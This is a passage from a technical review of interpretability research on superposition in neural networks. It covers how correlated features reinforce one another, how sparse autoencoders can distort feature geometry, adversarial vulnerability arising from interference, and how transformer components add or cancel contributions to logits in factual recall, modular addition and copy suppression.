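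Sharing dimensions helps only if κ is above 3. At or below 3, the first half of a dimension is worth no more to a feature than the second half, so the best solution gives whole dimensions to the m most important features. Above 3, each additional fraction of a dimension is worth less than the one before, so the best solution divides capacity so that every feature that shares would benefit equally from a little more. Features with importance above a threshold λ still get a full dimension, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. The value of λ depends on the width and on the importances of all the features.

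For features that are active with probability p and take values spread evenly around zero when active, κ is 1.8/p. Sharing begins once κ exceeds 3, which happens when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18, and among features that share, the most important can be 8.5 times as important as the least important. This links sparsity to superposition through the fourth moment, but the threshold of 3 is specific to this loss.

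Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). All three activations produced the same general pattern, with an abrupt switch between dropping a feature and storing it fully when features are dense, and a region of sharing when they are sparse. Within that region, capacity rose smoothly in the network that calculates a sum, but often stayed near one half in the autoencoder, where opposite pairs form.

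The quadratic network also spread its shared features over one large group of overlapping directions instead of many small polytopes. Its loss depends on the squares of the overlaps, so negative interference raises the loss as much as positive interference, and opposite directions have no advantage. The small polytopes therefore seem to come from the autoencoder's one-sided filter and its loss, not from superposition in general.

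### Groups that do not disturb one another

Perpendicular groups of features help the filter because features in different groups cannot interfere. Consider 60 equally important features in 30 dimensions, each active with probability 0.05. On average three are active at once, so a calculation that assumes a single active feature describes the whole network poorly. If the features form 30 perpendicular pairs of opposites, an active feature's partner is also active only 5 percent of the time, and its readout is exact the rest of the time. If all 60 directions overlapped with each other, an active feature would suffer some interference 95 percent of the time. The squared overlaps per feature could add up to the same total in both cases, but the pairs produce rare large errors instead of frequent small ones.

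Scherlis and colleagues proved that this grouping occurs whenever the features use the space fully, meaning that their dimensionalities add up to m. The features then split into perpendicular groups, each of which is a tight frame within its own subspace. A group can contain one feature or all of them.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure using the m × m matrix WWᵀ and extends the analysis to features that do not fit neatly into one group. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ show how densely the features fill different parts of the space. In the paper's example, the features "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are opposites on a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for the plane, which holds three features in two dimensions, and 2 for the line, which holds two features in one dimension.

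An eigenspace is the set of all directions with the same eigenvalue, and different eigenspaces are perpendicular. The overlap between two features is therefore the sum of their overlaps within each eigenspace, so features interfere only through eigenspaces they share. This is true of any division into perpendicular subspaces, and it rules out little interference if every feature is spread over all of them. But when the dimensionalities add up to m, a theorem shows that each feature lies in a single eigenspace, so features in different eigenspaces do not interfere.

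In their proof, Ivanov and colleagues weight each eigenvalue by the share of a feature's squared length that lies in its eigenspace. The feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed the squared length times the weighted average of the eigenvalues' reciprocals, and these upper limits, summed over all features, equal the number of dimensions in use. The dimensionalities can add up to m only if every feature reaches its limit, which requires all the eigenvalues with nonzero weight for a given feature to be equal.

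Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of the ReLU autoencoders on 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions, 50 levels of sparsity and two runs of each combination. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, although with very sparse features the total fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. The theorem also implies that dimensionality within an eigenspace should be proportional to squared length. They checked this on all 3.3 million features and found a better fit for less sparse features, which were more strictly confined to one eigenspace.

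A total close to m is stronger evidence in wide networks than in narrow ones, because random unit vectors would already give a total of about 15.8 in 16 dimensions, but only about 340 in 512.

The eigenspaces can also fail to separate groups that exist. If all of a network's features have directions of length one and form opposite pairs perpendicular to each other, every eigenvalue is 2 and the whole space is one eigenspace, although each feature interferes with only one other. A cube and a square antiprism likewise have the same eigenvalue, 8/3. Ivanov and colleagues have to examine the symmetries of the overlaps within an eigenspace to tell such arrangements apart. They have confirmed only in toy networks that the dimensionalities add up to m, so the theorem does not yet establish separate groups in a language model's residual stream.

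### When several features are active

The autoencoder has a ReLU for every feature, and its features are sparse, independent and never negative. An opposite pair would not work with negative values. If the first feature had value −1, h would be −1, and the second feature's readout would wrongly be 1. A property that can be positive or negative therefore has to be split into two features, such as "hotter than usual" and "colder than usual". These work well as an opposite pair because they never occur together.

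Even with nonnegative features, the filter can select the wrong one when two are active. Suppose five features have directions of length one arranged in a regular pentagon, and two features that are not neighbours both have value 1. Each receives destructive interference of −0.81 from the other and reads only 0.19. The inactive feature between them receives constructive interference of 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. Adding the bias of −0.31 that works for single features filters out both active features and leaves only the inactive one.

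An attacker can deliberately choose input changes whose interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues altered the inputs to their autoencoder by up to a tenth of the average input's length. To disturb feature i as much as possible, they changed every feature j in proportion to w_i·w_j, so that all the contributions to the readout had the same sign. If the feature directions w_i have length one, the squared change in the readout before the ReLU equals the squared size of the attack divided by the feature's dimensionality, D_i. The damage should therefore grow with the number of features per dimension, and in the experiments it more than tripled as superposition developed. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80 percent as large as the inputs.

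Ordinary data can cause the same problem if features tend to occur together. When features are independent, the opposite pair has a small error for small p because both are active with probability only p². If they are dependent and both are active with probability q, the expected error is 2q. This is lower than p, the error from always reading one feature as zero, only if q is below p/2. That means when one feature is active, the other must be active less than half the time. If the two always occur together, h is always zero and the error is 2p, twice the error from dropping one of them, however rare the features are.

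## How correlated features reinforce one another

Two features that always occur together can share a dimension perfectly if their directions are the same instead of opposite. Suppose w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2, so that h = (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and both readouts equal (f_1 + f_2)/2. If both features have value 1, each readout is the sum of 0.5 from signal and 0.5 from interference, which gives the correct value without a ReLU or a bias. If only one feature has value 1 and the other is 0, both readouts are 0.5, and it is impossible to tell from h which feature occurred.

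| Active features | Readouts, same direction | Squared error | Readouts, opposite directions with ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

If each feature is active with probability p and both are active with probability q, the expected error is p − q when they share a direction and 2q when they have opposite directions. Sharing a direction is therefore better if each feature is active more than a third of the time that the other is. Storing only one feature and always predicting the average of the other gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing a direction also beats this when q is above p², which is true of any two positively correlated features.

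### From two features to many

Prieto and colleagues extend this to any number of features, starting with an autoencoder that has tied weights and no ReLU. With the best bias, the network operates on each feature's deviation from its average, so f_i stands for that deviation here. The network then reconstructs the features as Pf, where P = WᵀW contains all the overlaps. By a classical result, the error is lowest when P is the projector onto the top m principal components, the m perpendicular directions along which the feature values vary most. This projector keeps the part of f that lies along those directions and removes the rest.

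If the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most m, the feature values never vary in any other direction, so the projector removes nothing and every readout is exact. The signal in the readout of feature i is P_ii f_i, because P_ii = |w_i|². The interference must make up the difference:

interference on feature i = (1 − P_ii) f_i

The diagonal entries of a projector lie between 0 and 1, so this interference never has the opposite sign from the signal, which makes it constructive. It is also helpful because it removes the error.

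Twelve features arranged in a circle, like the months, show how large this reinforcement can be. Suppose the value of feature i is cos(θ_i − φ), where the angles θ_i are 30 degrees apart and φ is the time of year. All twelve values depend on two numbers, cos φ and sin φ, so the covariance has rank 2 and two dimensions are enough to represent them. The projector onto those dimensions has entries P_ij = cos(θ_i − θ_j)/6, so each feature supplies only a sixth of its own readout and the other eleven supply the rest.

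In general, the diagonal entries of P add up to m, so the signal makes up an average of m/d of a feature's value. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is one sixteenth. The best linear readout of uncorrelated features also shrinks them by this factor, but interference from unrelated features adds only noise. If the features were correlated strongly enough to vary in only 4,096 dimensions, interference would supply the remaining fifteen sixteenths.

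Real data only approximate this, because some variation falls outside the top m components and the network loses it. If ε_i is the resulting error, the interference is (1 − P_ii) f_i − ε_i. The error can make absent features look slightly active, but a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out much of that. The two mechanisms can therefore work together, even on the same feature.

Weight decay penalises the sum of a network's squared weights, so it favours the correlated solution, the projector, over filtering if the two have similar errors. A network that relies on filtering needs directions with a length near one to keep its signals at full strength, so its squared weights add up to about d if it stores every feature. The projector's squared weights add up to exactly m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the projector. This argument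 compares two idealised solutions and does not predict the point at which a real network switches from one to the other.

### Bag-of-Words Superposition

To see which solution training finds, Prieto and colleagues first used 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a random point on a circle and made the features near that point more likely to be active. Networks without a ReLU learned the top principal components, as expected, which arranged the features in a circle. Networks with a ReLU learned the same arrangement when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, they instead paired features that rarely occur together and pointed them in opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough to give each pair its own dimension, which probably explains the switch. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the circle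 disappeared.

The main experiments, called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS), use the correlations between words in real text. Each passage combined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A ReLU autoencoder was trained to reconstruct which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words, each passage contained. It was trained on about 1.6 million passages and validated on 180,000.

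With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with R² below 0.3, fell into sensible clusters. A network can evidently place a word among related words before it can detect whether that word was in the passage, so a meaningful position does not prove that the feature can be recovered.

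In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the principal components of the month data alone already form a circle. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call it linear superposition when a linear decoder can recover features whose directions overlap, and nonlinear superposition when only a nonlinear decoder is accurate enough.

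The score of 0.98 shows that the months can be decoded without the ReLU, but not how much interference helps. Prieto and colleagues trained the decoder separately, so it could learn readout directions that cancel interference between the months. The space is easily large enough to allow this for twelve features.

Comparing the same word with and without its context is a more direct test. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members reach an R² above 0.5, because related words raise their readouts. Context brought the reconstruction closer to the correct value in 81 percent of the validation passages containing "Beatles" and in 81 percent of those containing "Christmas", whose output is only about 0.2 when it appears alone. Context helped in every passage containing "mbar", a unit of air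 pressure that occurs alongside other weather terms.

Most words still depended on the nonlinearity. In a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. The 522 words in linear superposition are weak evidence that the network used correlations. For uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear decoder add up to at most the number of dimensions, so as many as 1,600 uncorrelated words could reach 0.5 in this network.

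The balance also depended on the data. As the network grew wider, the feature directions for months became almost perpendicular, while those for the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement. Longer passages, which have stronger shared structure, made the network's output easier to reproduce with a linear decoder.

Prieto and colleagues state that BOWS leaves out much of what language models represent, that they tested only tied weights, and that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. They found clusters and a circle of months in the residual stream of a small two-layer transformer. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared in the text, which is close to the original task, so the result does not show that predicting the next word leads to the same solution.

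### Clusters and circles in language models

Full language models contain similar structures. SAE directions for related concepts tend to cluster, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched such clusters for circles. They grouped the SAE directions of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both models, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

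Co-occurrence in text may be enough to produce such circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved this for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. These embeddings assign each word one vector based on how often it appears near other words, and they represent the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the month matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The wave with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue, and its sine and cosine put the months on a circle. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of language models.

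Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the data, and the months still formed a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too, so a month's position can be inferred from its co-occurrence with them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

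This theory supports the idea that correlations produce the circles, but it weakens the case that the circles show helpful interference. In BOWS, the circle saves space and vanishes when the network has enough dimensions. In the embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, the circle exists even when there are as many dimensions as words, because training makes the overlaps match the co-occurrence statistics. A circle in a language model could therefore form without a shortage of dimensions.

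The benefit in BOWS also depends on several months appearing in one passage. If the residual stream at the token "April" only had to identify that month, interference from neighbouring months would not help. If the months were unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, an active "April" would give "March" and "May" readouts of 0.87 even though neither was present.

### Twelve features or one

Engels and colleagues interpret the circle as one two-dimensional feature instead of twelve overlapping one-dimensional features. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they vary more or less independently, and a set of dog breeds might fail because only one breed applies at a time. Real data rarely satisfy such definitions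 exactly, so they measured how close each group came to satisfying them. The groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. They then moved the representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral 7B also placed "very early" on a given day nearer to the previous day, and "very late" nearer to the next day.

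These experiments show that the models read the day or month from the plane of the circle, but not that they do calendar arithmetic there. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

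Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features that can form circles. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "April", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, and a linear readout returns the number. Presence-coding features form a circle only if correlations and limited space cause them to. Value-coding features for the sine and cosine of an angle form a circle when plotted against each other, even if their directions are perpendicular and there is no superposition.

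They demonstrated value coding on two tasks without correlations between inputs. One network learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from zero after 112. Another learned the compass direction from one US city to another, for the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once in the data. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then removed either the value-coding directions or everything else from the embeddings:

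| What remains | Accuracy, compass directions | Accuracy, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding directions only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions take up less than a tenth of the dimensions but carry most of the information these networks use. Removing the other dimensions raised the loss on the compass task from 0.05 to 0.29, so they are not entirely redundant.

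Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a structure matches the correlations in the data. This works for their two tasks, where the data have no correlations, but it cannot determine why a language model represents months in a circle. Months have cyclic correlations in text, and an angle is also useful for answering questions about the calendar. Both explanations could be right, with co-occurrence creating the circle and later layers learning to read an angle from it. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that one representation could combine both kinds of feature, such as which city a text mentions and where that city is.

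### How an SAE can create clusters

Clusters of SAE directions are harder to interpret than the circles, because the SAE itself can produce them. If a model has a single circular feature, the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning many directions around the circle, each for a small arc, instead of two that are active together. These directions form a cluster, which Engels and colleagues rely on in their search. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes learning many such directions as one of two ways SAEs capture curved structures. The other is to learn a small group of directions whose combinations cover the whole structure. A cluster may therefore come from one multidimensional feature rather than many correlated features.

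SAEs can also mix features that the model stores separately. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few directions merges correlated features, because reconstructing several features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. In the toy example, an SAE with enough directions recovered the true features. Allowing too few active directions per input can also cause mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a toy SAE used 1.8 directions on average where the data had 2 active features. Its directions picked up a positive part of a positively correlated feature and a negative part of a negatively correlated one, but there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. Such mixing makes the directions of positively correlated features look more alike than they are in the model.

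SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different overlaps between features, depending on their design. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. They multiplied the overlap between each pair of feature directions by the average product of the two features' activations, so an overlap counts only if the features are active together. The most restricted SAE read and wrote along the same directions, with fixed lengths and no bias. In this SAE, pairs of features that were often strongly active together had nearly perpendicular or slightly opposed directions. Adding a bias, letting the strength of the reading vary, or separating the reading directions from the writing directions shifted many of these pairs towards positive overlap.

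Separating the reading and writing directions had the largest effect. Positive and negative overlaps together then accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length, and their net contribution was positive, at 15 to 25 percent. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet also have biases and separate reading and writing directions, so part of the positive overlap between their directions may come from this design. Costa and Tolooshams warn that positive overlap does not by itself mean that the reconstruction is better or that the model benefits.

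Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months both with SAEs and in the principal components of the models' own activations. They also changed Mistral 7B's answers by moving points within the plane that the SAE had identified.

### When the correlations change

Helpful interference depends on features occurring together as they did in training. A feature that appears without the features it usually occurs with lacks their interference, so its readout is too low, like "Christmas" with its output of 0.2. If those features appear without it, they still raise its readout. A negative bias can filter this out, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this works only while the total interference stays within the range the bias allows for. An attacker can exceed that range, as Elhage and colleagues did when they attacked their autoencoder.

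Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied such attacks on a small classifier. Its input contains evidence for d classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m dimensions and then calculates a score for each class. An attack succeeds if a small change to the input changes the network's answer but not the correct one. To raise the score of class t relative to class s most efficiently, an attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

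w_i·(w_t − w_s)

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for any other class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the directions of s and t. In one of the paper's examples, classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker wants the network to answer 2 instead of 1, so the difference is (−1, 1). A third class at (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 0 with this difference, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for it. If the third class is at (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, and the attacker should change the evidence for it more than for class 1 or 2.

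Attacks that a standard search algorithm found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with about zero for random changes. An independent replication in 2026 reached almost 1.00, probably because it let the search continue after the first wrong answer. It also confirmed that the classifier becomes less robust as more classes share each dimension. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under attack:

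| Classes per dimension | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The numbers differ partly because the replicators trained their two-dimension networks for four times as long and used a stronger attack on their five-dimension networks.

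Correlations make these attacks transfer more easily between networks. When the classes were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and an attack designed for one network worked on another 5 percent of the time. When classes were correlated in pairs, the rate was 33 percent. When they had cyclic correlations like those of the months, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and the rate was 98 percent. Two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. An attacker without access to a network could therefore train another on similar data, design an attack for it, and use that attack on the original.

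Stevinson and colleagues report that when two classes tend to occur together, their directions become perpendicular, which avoids interference. The replicators saw this only when the network had dimensions to spare. In very narrow networks, the two directions merged as the correlation grew stronger, as in the two-feature case with w = 1/√2. The networks probably avoid merging when they can because a classifier has to determine which of two active classes has more evidence, and it cannot do that if they share a direction. An autoencoder can still reconstruct both features from a shared direction if their values are usually equal.

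Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of all the other classes. On a ten-class dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which favours helpful interference in BOWS, may therefore also give attackers more interference to exploit.

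Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons. They studied the output directions of classifiers, where the features are known in advance. It is still an open question how much of a language model's vulnerability comes from interference in its residual stream.

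## How layers reinforce and cancel each other's writes

A feature's readout also depends on how many components write to that feature. In a trained transformer, dozens of attention heads and MLPs can raise the same readout while others lower it, even if no feature directions overlap. Researchers have mostly measured this at the model's final readout, which scores possible next tokens, because they know which directions that readout uses.

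### Direct logit attribution

A transformer ends by giving every token y in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which is the inner product of the normalised final vector with the token's output vector u_y. Before normalisation, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have written, so the logit is a sum as well. If o_c is the output of component c, and s is the root mean square of the final vector's entries,

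logit(y) = Σ_c (γ ⊙ o_c)·u_y / s

Direct logit attribution treats each term as one component's contribution. Researchers usually measure each contribution relative to its average over the vocabulary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues also split the head's contribution by source token.

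*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) relates these contributions to causal effects. A component's contribution is its direct effect, the amount the logit would fall if the component's output were set to zero while s and all other outputs stayed fixed. Its total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers, and can differ widely from the direct effect.

Attribution doesn't determine which direction a component writes along. A head that adds 0.3 to a readout for "Italy" could have written 0.3 units along the Italy direction, or one unit along a Rome direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Removing the part of the write along the Italy direction leaves nothing in the first case and a vector of length 0.95 in the second. To test a presumed direction, one can keep only the part of the write along it and measure how much of the component's effect on the model's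 whole output remains. Components that write along perpendicular directions can still reinforce each other if the readout direction lies between them.

### Factual recall

In the Colosseum example, most of the components could not produce the correct country alone, but together they make Italy the top prediction. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in 106 hand-written prompts about ten relations, such as an athlete's sport or a country's capital. They classified attention heads by which tokens their contribution to the correct answer came from. In a subject head, tokens such as "Colosseum" supply more than ten times as much of that contribution as tokens such as "country". In a relation head, the reverse is true, and mixed heads fall in between.

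| Component | Share of the correct logit, all prompts | Increase in loss without its direct contribution, country prompts | The same, sport prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 375% | 346% |
| MLPs | 30% | 207% | 483% |

The shares exclude several components that suppress the correct answer, so they describe only reinforcement. The loss figures show that each kind of component matters, but how much it matters varies widely between relations.

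Subject heads often supply facts that the prompt doesn't ask for. For Michael Jordan, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for a country. Relation heads promote much the same list of sports for every athlete, and swapping their outputs between athletes did not reduce performance on average. Subject and relation information can also reinforce each other within a single mixed head. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one such head's contribution from the relation tokens is 1.08 for "games" and 1.03 for "basketball", so the relation alone favours the wrong word. Adding the contribution from the subject tokens raises "basketball" to 1.43, ahead of "games" at 1.35.

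A toy example by Chughtai and colleagues shows why weak evidence is enough. To recognise multiples of 6, a network could add 1 for even numbers, add 1 for multiples of 3, and always subtract 1.5. A multiple of 6 scores 0.5, and every other number scores −0.5 or less, so the two tests together identify multiples of 6 even though neither can do so alone. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models prefer this kind of solution because it needs fewer consecutive steps, and because slightly raising the logits of wrong answers does little harm once the correct logit is well ahead.

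The same three types of head appeared in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. The types were less distinct in Pythia-6.9b, where relation heads often picked out the correct sport. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens, one of these heads instead promoted the same sports for every subject. The subject's identity had evidently reached the relation tokens at an earlier layer.

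Subject and relation heads promote different lists of tokens, so they do not all write along one direction. They reinforce each other only through the parts of their writes that overlap with the output vector for the correct answer. For the Colosseum, the head that contributes 1.26 to "Italy" also contributes 1.18 to "Italian" and 0.94 to "Rome". These attributions are ambiguous, because the head may write several features or one whose direction overlaps with all three output vectors. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models store such correlated facts in superposition. Deleting the part of the head's write along each output vector in turn, and checking whether the other logits also fall, would help distinguish the two cases.

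### Adding cosines

In a small transformer that does modular addition, the reinforcement is simple enough to calculate. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model with a 128-dimensional stream to add two numbers modulo 113, training on 30 percent of all pairs. The model memorised these quickly, but it started to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

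The trained model represents a number a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, for the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs into cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). The output weights then calculate, for every candidate answer c,

cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a+b−c))

and add up the results for the five frequencies. A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the model's logits.

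Every cosine has its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, where a+b−c is zero or a multiple of 113. The table gives the values for the correct answer and three wrong ones, with equal weights:

| Answer is off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
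| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One frequency alone would barely separate the correct answer from the highest-scoring wrong one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. The other frequencies give their highest wrong scores to different answers, so adding all five increases the correct answer's lead from 0.002 to 2.41. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then off by 16. The scores of all 113 answers add up to zero, so the wrong answers average slightly less than zero.

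Ablations, which remove part of a network's activity to see what changes, support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines from the MLP's activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

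The reinforcing writes here lie along several directions. Most neurons handle a single frequency and affect the logits only through its sine and cosine patterns. Patterns of different frequencies are perpendicular as vectors of 113 logits, and each answer's readout adds their contributions.

Interference between features explains the scores of the wrong answers. The model fits 113 answers into ten dimensions. When the weights are equal, the answers' vectors form a tight frame, the arrangement with the smallest total overlap. The largest cosine between two answers is 2.59/5, or 0.52. This overlap is harmless because only one answer is correct at a time, so its signal always exceeds the interference on the others.

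*Progress measures* describes one solution, but later work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms. One-layer MLPs without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. If the frequencies have equal weights, they cancel equally at every wrong answer, so the correct answer scores 56 and each wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. This takes 112 dimensions instead of ten. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also studies networks without attention, and attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training favours parts of a network with lucky starting weights.

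### Addition in pretrained models

Language models that learned from ordinary text use similar features to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively. The residual stream at a number's token was well described by a straight line plus a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix because the points circle as they move along the line.

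Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with a different first number and then inserting the fitted helix vector for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's own vector for that number raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, about 20 of its 448 attention heads account for most of attention's contribution to the answer. Eleven of them mainly copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. If the output added four equally weighted cosines, as in the small transformer, the correct answer would score 4, an answer off by one would score 1.12, and an answer off by ten would score 3.81. Answers that differ by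 100 would score the same, so only the linear part of the helix could separate them. In GPT-J, features with longer periods are larger, which should make errors of ten less likely.

The directions for different periods are mostly perpendicular, so here too the readout has to combine separate directions. Several MLPs contribute to the same helix, but Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix separately at each layer. Their fits show that the layers represent the same functions of the numbers, but not whether they write those functions in the same planes. Comparing the fitted planes between layers could check this.

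There is stronger evidence for the representation than for the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" in individual neurons. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that reads a feature with period 10 could act as a rule about the last digit, and many such rules would still have to add up to a correct answer.

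### Copy suppression

Some components regularly lower logits that earlier components have raised. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines one of these, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This destructive interference between components reduces the model's loss on average.

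McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head reduced the loss most, and 80 percent of the sample fitted this description. The head's weights also support this description. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

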